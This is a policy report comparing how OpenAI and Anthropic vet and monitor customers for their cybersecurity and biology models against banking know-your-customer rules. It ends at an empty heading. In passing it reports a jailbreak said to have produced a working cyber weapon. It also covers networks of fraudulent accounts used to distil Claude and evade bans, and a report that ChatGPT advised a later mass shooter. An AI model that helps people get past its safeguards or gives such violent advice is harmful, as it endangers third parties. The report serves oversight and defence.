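An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. The key is a small device that approves each login, and a fake website cannot steal and reuse that approval as it could a password. In May, OpenAI announced a requirement for stronger login protection, but only for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models. In August it extended the requirement to every individual in Daybreak and specified physical keys. It later gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

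Organisations first describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI next assesses whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Governments have their own application form. Red also requires single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins from one place.

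OpenAI announced its strongest specialist model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. An organisation with Red must apply separately for this model and, by default, can reach it through OpenAI's programming interface only from pre-approved internet addresses.

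After approval, an administrator must still switch on the new access for particular staff or projects, and in many cases the user must also select it before making a request. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass it on to their own clients. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access.

### OpenAI's two biology programmes

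OpenAI offers one programme for biology research with its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of specialist models for the life sciences. Both are for organisations.

Applicants for the first programme must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and are authorised to apply on its behalf, and that their research fits its mission. Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer promises that the form is accurate, that it will report material changes, and that it will use the programme only for the research in its approved application. It also agrees to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms.

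The applicant organisation also confirms on the form that employees can report misconduct, that it limits insider risk (for instance with background checks where appropriate), and that a named person oversees access. These requirements are sensible because an honest university may still employ a dishonest researcher.

OpenAI's contract gives it a baseline for monitoring, much as a customer's stated purpose does for a bank. The baseline is more useful when the application is specific. If a laboratory writes that it will design vaccines against two named viruses, a request about a third stands out. But "computational biology", one of OpenAI's examples of acceptable uses, would cover nearly anything.

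For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* lists similar governance and security requirements, and adds a government ID check and basic information about the business. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier work and includes a stronger model. Customers need another review to move from Discovery to Research. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan.

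OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, whereas a bank monitors its higher-risk customers more closely. OpenAI doesn't explain this choice. The most likely reason is that Research customers have passed a more demanding review, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring for Discovery customers. But the Research models can do more, so a dishonest customer who got through that review could do more harm.

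### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic may ask for identity documents when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during its integrity checks, or as part of "other safety and compliance measures". The last phrase is broad, so a customer can't easily predict when Anthropic will ask.

Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, whereas the FATF standard is more flexible about digital identity. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the documents, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

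Customers can still lose their accounts after passing an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost access after verifying their identities. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and these complaints alone can't establish it. If it was, the company would be treating nationality as decisive rather than as one risk factor among several.

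### Anthropic's three levels for cybersecurity

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. It now has three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Authorised attacks to test systems, and building the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
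| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | Also proof of experience, such as an accreditation or a recent test report | Also permission to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security | At least two steps to log in | Login that resists fake websites, devices the organisation controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and protection against malicious software |
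| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require a phishing-resistant login method, and customers can no longer use long-lived access keys for their software.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic includes its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models at every access level and varies the safeguards. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. The level depends mainly on what the customer wants to do, and Anthropic expects a different kind of evidence for each level.

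For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one item from a short list that includes a professional accreditation or recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Independent checks are better than accepting the customer's own account, as many banks in the FSA's review did. But credit for finding a flaw, though it proves skill, doesn't show that a firm is honest, since a capable criminal could earn it too.

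Anthropic can enforce some of its security requirements through software but has to rely on the customer's word for others. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that access works only in workspaces (separate areas of a customer's account) that meet the programme's conditions. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the total, so a firm with 70 testers and six administrators would have 76 users and lose Red Team Access for everyone. By contrast, the organisation only attests that it has carried out background checks on its staff.

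Specialized Access has the most thorough checks, because Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Governments supervise banks but don't normally help them choose their customers. The US government may know about threats that a company can't see. But a European power company that wants its grid tested at this level depends partly on a foreign government, which may have its own interests in the decision.

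### The AI checks compared with the FATF's measures

| FATF measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | ID check for individuals; business check by Persona for Daybreak organisations | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; name, address and registration number for organisations |
| Beneficial ownership | No published question about owners; the content of the business check is not public | No published question about owners |
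| Purpose | Description of the security work or research; use only within the approved scope | Description of the security work; separate approval for work on behalf of clients |
| Source of wealth | None | None |
| Senior approval | For GPT-Rosalind, an owner or administrator of the customer's account accepts the terms | For client work, an officer of the customer signs off; the US government helps review Specialized Access |
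| Monitoring | Monitoring of use; stricter for GPT-Rosalind Discovery than for Research | Customers must let Anthropic retain data, with limited exemptions; people review automated flags |

The senior approval row is a weaker match than it looks. A bank's own senior manager approves a risky customer, but the owner or officer in the table works for the customer seeking access. Their signature makes someone accountable without providing an independent assessment of the risk. Neither company publishes which of its own staff must approve the riskiest applicants.

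Monitoring depends on whether the company keeps a record of what customers ask the model to do. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cybersecurity programme, except for organisations that already have an exemption for certain models. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no such record, but customers can request it separately.

Both companies examine the customer's purpose more closely than a bank would for an ordinary current account, and ask more about the customer's own security than FATF standards require. Security matters because anyone who steals a verified customer's login gets that customer's access, however well the company checked the customer. A bank faces the same danger but can try to stop or recover the payments, whereas an AI company can't take back an exploit its model has already written.

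AI companies pay much less attention to ownership. Suppose Clara holds 30% of a testing firm with a respected accreditation on behalf of her brother, the foreign deputy minister. A bank would have to identify him and apply the measures for politically exposed persons. Anthropic would learn the firm's name, address and registration number and who submitted the application, but none of these would identify him. OpenAI's business check may go further, because "Know Your Business" checks in banking normally include ownership. However, OpenAI does not publish what Persona asks.

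The companies look more carefully at the other part of the definition of a beneficial owner, the person on whose behalf a customer acts. OpenAI bars customers from using Daybreak to serve their own clients and directs those who want to do so to a partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. In October it considered applications only for services in which the customer's own staff operate the model. By December it also accepted some applications for defensive products, if clients cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

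The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed "who the work is ultimately for" as a factor in eligibility. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities may be passed on or used for something else. It also considers whether the law where the customer operates could force the customer to hand over its access. This resembles a bank's assessment of country risk, although Anthropic doesn't publish a list of countries.

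Neither company requires anything equivalent to a source-of-wealth check, which is understandable because AI companies worry less about where a customer's money came from than about what the customer will do with the model. Anthropic comes closest by asking about a testing team's past work, which also uses a customer's history to test a claim about the present.

Spending can also reveal a hidden client. Suppose a two-person testing firm earns USD 100,000 a year but spends USD 50,000 a month on an AI model. That is USD 600,000 a year, six times its income, so someone else must be paying. The firm could pass every published identity and experience check without having to name that person.

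## Which triggers should raise the level of checks for AI access

A customer-based trigger raises the level of checks because of who the customer is or how it behaves. A rule about spending is one example, and without one, a provider would not notice a two-person firm that spends six times its income on an AI model. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do or what the access allows. Banks use both kinds of rule. They apply enhanced due diligence to a foreign minister because of her office, and the FATF gives private banking as an example of a higher-risk product.

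A useful trigger should track possible harm, be visible to the provider before the harm occurs, and be hard to avoid. The eight most obvious candidates differ a lot on these tests:

| Candidate | Does it track possible harm? | Can the provider see it in time? | Is it easy to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability in a dangerous field | Yes, if the tests resemble real work | Yes, before release | Only by using another company's model |
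| Fewer refusals | Closely | Yes, the provider grants them | Sometimes, by tricking the model |
| Fine-tuning rights | Closely, if the customer chooses the training data | The right, yes; its effect only after testing | Only by using another company's model |
| Access to weights | Very closely | Yes, but only until the handover | By theft, or by downloading an open model |
| No data retention | Indirectly, because it hides misuse | Yes, the customer has to ask | No |
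| High volume | Weakly | Only as the volume builds up | Yes, by splitting the work |
| Resale | Fairly well, because the end users are unknown | Often only if the customer declares it | Yes, by not declaring it |
| Customer type | Partly | Sometimes, from public records | Yes, through a front company |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To use capability as a trigger, a provider needs a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it.

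Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces of text that actually come next. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely pieces. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

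Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

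This proposal is about how fast companies build stronger models, not about their customers. But if every model had one agreed score, providers would be tempted to use it to set the level of customer checks too, so the score's faults matter here.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it measures a model after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure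 of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149.

A provider that set its checks by perplexity would therefore have checked GPT-4.5's customers more strictly than those of the more capable o3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out a larger mismatch in the same data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). He writes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little in pretraining.

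Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Even if nobody cheats, scores from different companies are hard to compare because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. In the example above, a model that divided the same passage into two pieces instead of three, but gave the whole passage the same probability, would have a perplexity of 8 (the square root of 64) instead of 4.

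Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty training tasks have already contributed to recent incidents. This is a good objection to a limit on development, but it matters less for customer checks. He suggests also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall capability would be a better basis for customer checks than perplexity, but it is still too general, because a provider deciding whether to check a biologist needs to know what the model can do in biology.

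### From test scores to laboratory work

Tests in the right field can also mislead. By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether this ability helped beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together used a harmless virus to model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the software that normally screens for dangerous requests.

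Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for designing DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

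The trial doesn't prove that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also about a year and a half old and much weaker than current ones.

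The trial is still a good reason not to set triggers by written tests alone. It also poses a problem for any trigger based only on capability. The researchers suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist can do both. The people who could do the most damage with a strong biology model may therefore look like the best applicants on paper.

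Measured capability is harder to avoid than most of the other triggers, because a customer can't change a model's test results by lying on a form. But the customer can go to a provider with weaker checks. Providers also choose their own tests, and may be reluctant to find that their best-selling model needs stricter checks.

### Fewer refusals, fine-tuning and weights

What a customer can do depends on the safeguards as well as the model. In OpenAI's own test, its specialist cybersecurity model completed nearly all the advanced requests, while its general model with ordinary safeguards completed almost none. Access to a model that refuses fewer requests is therefore a strong trigger for extra checks, and it is easy to observe because the provider decides who gets it. The trigger's main weakness is that a customer can get much of the same help without extra checks by finding a jailbreak, a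 way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples, can weaken the safeguards the provider built into it. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to all paying developers in August 2024. In May 2025 it offered a more powerful method, reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini reasoning model, only to organisations whose identity it had verified. The identity check for the more powerful method is a simple example of a capability-based trigger. Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then its smallest model, through Amazon's cloud service from late 2024. These models are now old, and the terms may have changed.

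A provider that hosts the fine-tuned model can examine the training data and test the model before the customer uses it. It can then base the level of checks on how much the customer can change the model. A shop that wants product descriptions in its own style could choose from a few fixed options and would need little checking. A customer who wants to train a strong biology model on data it chooses should get enhanced due diligence.

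Access to weights should have the strictest checks. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can suspend an account the same day. Once the provider has handed over the weights, it can no longer see what the customer does or take the model back. Ongoing due diligence is then impossible, so the provider must rely entirely on its initial checks.

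If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it has no customers to check. Checks on who receives the weights therefore make sense only when a company shares them privately, for example with a government laboratory or a cloud company.

### No data retention and resale

A customer may ask the provider to keep no record of its requests. This would leave the provider with much less evidence for noticing misuse or investigating it afterwards, though it gives the customer no new capability. The nearest banking equivalent is a customer who wants an account that the bank won't monitor, which no bank could lawfully offer.

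AI companies offer to turn off their record-keeping, and many customers have good reasons to ask for this. A hospital may not want to leave patients' details on another company's servers, and a law firm has to protect its clients' secrets. The request is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. But a customer can't hide it from the provider, because only the provider can stop its own record-keeping.

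The best response is probably to replace the lost monitoring. OpenAI requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. If a provider can't find a substitute, it should do more checks before granting access, as it would before handing over weights.

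Resale puts an unknown person between the provider and the model's real user. Anthropic's rules for client work depend on whether clients can direct the model or see its raw output.

This distinction matches the possible harm well, because a client who can give the model instructions has almost the same access as the customer. But a reseller can choose not to disclose its clients. The provider might notice that an account supposedly used by five people is active all day and night in a dozen languages, but a careful reseller with three clients would look like any other small firm. A ban on undeclared resale is still useful, since it lets the provider close the account without proving that anyone misused the model.

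### High volume and checks on computing power

Volume is the easiest trigger to measure but one of the worst indicators of harm. A shop's customer-service software may send a million harmless requests a day, while a criminal needs only a few good answers. A customer can also split its work between several accounts, as Binance's customers could. A departure from the customer's expected volume is more informative, which is why the two-person testing firm's bill is suspicious but the same bill for a large bank would not be.

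The case for using volume as a trigger is stronger when customers rent computing power to train their own models, because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who exceed a set threshold of computing power. They based the proposal on banking rules, including the FATF standards.

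Under one proposal, a cloud company would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit that purpose. It would report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. The profile could include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, origin in a country on the FATF's black list, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

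The threshold would be a total number of calculations, which cloud companies can work out from a customer's bills without looking at its data. For example, a customer using 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵, so this customer would be above it. If the customer could divide the project equally between two cloud companies, each would see less than 1.6 × 10²⁵, and neither would have to check it. Egan and Heim compare this to bank customers splitting up cash deposits. They want cloud companies to share information to detect such splitting, but warn that American competition law may be an obstacle.

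They also acknowledged that some dangerous models need little computing power, and that better training methods would make any fixed threshold outdated. Anthropic's recent figures support the second point. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ as its general threshold for reporting large models to the government.

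The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in a rule it proposed in January 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programmes and report foreign customers' large AI training projects. The Secretary of Commerce could also have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the proposal partly as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services.

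President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the main basis for the part on AI training. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by renting the same chips remotely.

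The new rule combines a customer-based trigger with a volume trigger. It requires data centres to look through a subsidiary to its parent, much as a bank looks through a holding company, but the rule depends on where the parent is based rather than which person owns it. Egan and Heim had wanted checks on anyone who used enough computing power, including Americans.

### Military, intelligence and police customers

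Anthropic is extra cautious about cybersecurity applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This is the closest AI companies come to a rule for politically exposed persons (PEPs).

As with politically exposed persons (PEPs), extra caution towards a government customer is based on its position and implies no wrongdoing. In both cases, the customer may have power over the company that is supposed to check it. An AI company that checks a government takes a larger risk than a bank clerk who questions a minister. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its technology.

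Unlike a minister who takes a bribe, an intelligence agency that uses a model to break into a foreign power station may be following its own country's law, so proof that its work is legal doesn't settle whether a provider should help. The FATF requires four specific measures for foreign politically exposed persons (PEPs) and objects to banks refusing customers only because they are PEPs. Anthropic's caution, by contrast, is one of several factors in a decision that can end in refusal, and no outside standard limits it.

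The trigger is also easier to avoid. A minister's office is usually public knowledge, but a contractor's work for an intelligence agency may be secret. Anthropic's published criteria don't specify how much of a firm's work must be for such agencies before they count as its main customers. A software firm that earns 60% of its income from a defence ministry could move half of those contracts to a sister company. Its own share would fall to about 43%, and it would look like a mostly civilian business on its application. A provider could stop this by asking about the whole group and its owners, as a bank would.

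### The order against foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The order used nationality as a customer-based trigger, but Anthropic had no way of observing customers' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

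The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address may show that someone is in Chicago, but not whether she is American or Canadian. The company therefore cut off both models within hours for everyone, including Americans, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The public can't tell who was right. But if the safeguards had failed, nationality was a poor basis for limiting the damage,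 because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

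On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic could apply this exemption because it depended on a list of organisations rather than each user's passport. The department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, reports that Anthropic agreed to add software that blocks harmful cybersecurity requests and to give the government early access to its models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, though its new safeguards initially sent some ordinary programming tasks to a weaker model.

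Governments could make a nationality rule workable by having providers collect every user's nationality in advance. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect this information. But checking millions of passports would be a lot of work for a trigger that predicts harm so poorly, and a foreign intelligence service could easily recruit an American to open an account.

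### Four applicants

Neither kind of trigger works well alone, as four invented applicants to an AI company show:

- Greta, a schoolteacher, wants an ordinary model to help her plan lessons.
- A large public hospital wants fewer refusals so that its security team can test the hospital's own network.
- A translation company that works mainly for a foreign defence ministry wants an ordinary model to translate equipment manuals.
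- A three-person biology start-up, founded two months ago, wants to fine-tune a strong biology model for a client it won't name. It also wants the provider to keep no data.

Suppose simplified due diligence means a name and a payment card, with the purpose inferred from the product. Standard due diligence adds a verified identity, the beneficial owner and a stated purpose. Enhanced due diligence adds independent evidence of that purpose and closer monitoring. A capability-based rule and a customer-based rule could both use simplified due diligence by default. The capability-based rule requires enhanced due diligence when a customer wants fewer refusals or fine-tuning in a dangerous field. The customer-based rule requires it when a customer mainly serves armed or secret services, or acts for someone it won't identify.

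The two rules can work together if the access sets the minimum level of checks and a customer risk factor raises that level by one, up to enhanced.

| Applicant | Capability-based rule | Customer-based rule | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | Simplified | Simplified | Simplified |
| Hospital | Enhanced | Simplified | Enhanced |
| Translation company | Simplified | Enhanced | Standard |
| Biology start-up | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced, and refusal unless it names the client |

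The capability-based rule puts the hospital and the start-up at the same level, although the hospital is easy to verify and has an obvious reason to test its own network. It also takes no account of the translation company's military client. The customer-based rule gives the hospital powerful hacking tools after checking little more than a payment card, which is the worst result in the table. It also requires as much checking for the translation company as for the start-up, although the translation company could do little harm with an ordinary model.

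Under the combined rule, the hospital gets enhanced due diligence, but the provider can concentrate on who will hold the logins and which systems they may test, because it has little reason to investigate who owns a public hospital. The provider identifies the translation company's owners and records the purpose. If the company later asks for fewer refusals in cybersecurity, the checks rise to enhanced, and the provider already knows whom the company works for. The start-up can't get access until it names its client, since the provider would otherwise be checking the wrong party.

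The combined rule also takes less work than applying enhanced due diligence whenever either rule calls for it. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 2% want sensitive access, 3% have a customer risk factor, and the two are independent. Then 49,400 customers meet at least one condition. At five hours each, enhanced due diligence on all of them would take 247,000 hours. Under the combined rule, only the 20,000 who want sensitive access would need enhanced due diligence, which would take 100,000 hours. The other 29,400 would get standard due diligence, much of which software can do.

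This saving depends on ordinary access being fairly safe. If someone finds a jailbreak that makes the ordinary model as useful to hackers as the specialist one, the provider has given dangerous access to customers it knows only by name and payment card. It would then have to repair the safeguards quickly or raise the minimum level of checks for all users of that model. Even without a jailbreak, the rule can't detect a dishonest member of the hospital's security team who uses approved access to attack another organization's network.

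## Monitoring, suspension and reporting of AI accounts

The hospital's dishonest tester would pass the entry checks, because those checks cover the hospital and its planned use. To catch him later, the provider has to compare what he does with what the hospital said it would do, which requires a record of both.

### The approved purpose as a yardstick

Under OpenAI's biology terms, a laboratory approved to design vaccines against two viruses must report in writing if it starts work on a third. If it doesn't, it commits a material breach of contract, even if the new research is harmless. OpenAI can then ask for more documents, attach new conditions, or suspend access without a refund. When Freya's cafe received foreign transfers, her bank had to work out for itself whether the business had changed, whereas OpenAI can cite the form.

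The terms also leave much of the monitoring to the customer, who must report misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI presumably means 24 hours from discovery, but as written, the period begins when the misuse occurs, so a laboratory that learns in May of a technician's misuse in March has already missed the deadline.

The larger problem is that a laboratory may lose access halfway through a project if it reports its own technician, and the terms promise no leniency for doing so. Banks don't rely on customers to report themselves. The clause is still useful after an incident, because OpenAI can end the contract over late notice without proving that the laboratory's managers knew about the misuse.

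Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" in its cybersecurity programme. Narrowing is a useful alternative to withdrawal. If a testing firm loses its experienced staff, for example, Anthropic could move it from Red Team Access to Defense Access, and the firm could keep studying malicious software. But Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for narrowing a grant, and OpenAI can suspend biology access at its "sole discretion". By contrast, a British bank that drops a customer for commercial reasons must now normally give 90 days' notice and explain its decision.

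### When the provider keeps no records

Under zero data retention, software can still screen each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare requests over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message may seem harmless even when a pattern across several conversations does not.

Suppose the hospital's tester asks thirty questions over six weeks. Each could be about the hospital's own network, but together they describe the network of a company across town. If the provider deletes every question after answering it, nobody can review the thirty together, and the provider can't check whether its model was used if the company later complains of an attack.

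Anthropic requires data retention in its cybersecurity programme for this reason, and by default it also requires that people can review automated flags. In October 2026, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude models, did not yet support this human review. Anthropic therefore admitted only Bedrock customers that already had an exemption from data retention for its Fable 5.1 model. It had already decided to trust the customers it can monitor least, which is reasonable if they passed a demanding review to get the exemption. The programme's rules don't describe that review.

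OpenAI uses Private Safety Processing in place of ordinary records, while Anthropic plans to rely on storage that the customer controls. Customer-controlled storage should work well against a dishonest employee, since the customer, such as a hospital, would want to help. It would work less well against a dishonest firm, unless Anthropic can search the data before the firm deletes it.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

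A provider that reviews accounts one at a time may find nothing wrong, even with complete records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to do it with Claude, and it doesn't sell access in China.

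The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, about 13 million of them for MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. If the developers had spread their traffic evenly, a review of every account with more than 5,000 exchanges would have missed all of these accounts. Many of the requests also looked like ordinary data analysis or programming. They became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times.

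The developers bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Binance's customers similarly got around a withdrawal limit by opening more accounts.

Anthropic has a stake in this story, since the three companies are its competitors and it uses the case to argue for chip export controls. According to TechInformed, none of the three had responded publicly when the accusations appeared. But the evidence about checks on single accounts doesn't depend on who was behind the networks.

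Anthropic responded by sharing technical information with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and by building tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the networks had exploited most. Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive, but perhaps not by enough to deter a network. If a network paid real people USD 20 each to verify an account and hand it over, 24,000 accounts would cost it USD 480,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. The provider would then have to compare accounts to find the ones the network had bought, as with India's cash hoarders.

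### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a later lawsuit quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Staff reviewed the account and banned it. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, 2026). On 10 February 2026, the account's owner attacked the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Eight people died, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and 27 were wounded (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

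In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police (O'Leary, 2026). A bank's threshold is much lower, because it must report whenever it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if nothing is about to happen.

The attacker had also opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. She learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, while the police knew nothing. Banks, by contrast, must report a suspicion and keep it from the customer. Secrecy isn't always right when the suspected risk is violence, since an interruption or an offer of help might change someone's mind. But banning her without reporting her lost the advantages of secrecy without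 leading to an investigation.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the case, and mental health experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Some of the changes were under way before the attack. Afterwards, the company promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software.

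No one can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later, because the police would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously and find legal grounds to act. The full content of the conversations is also uncertain. In September the American magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources, reported that ChatGPT had given the attacker advice about mass killings. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article and that the police investigation continues. British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and its chief executive.

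### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

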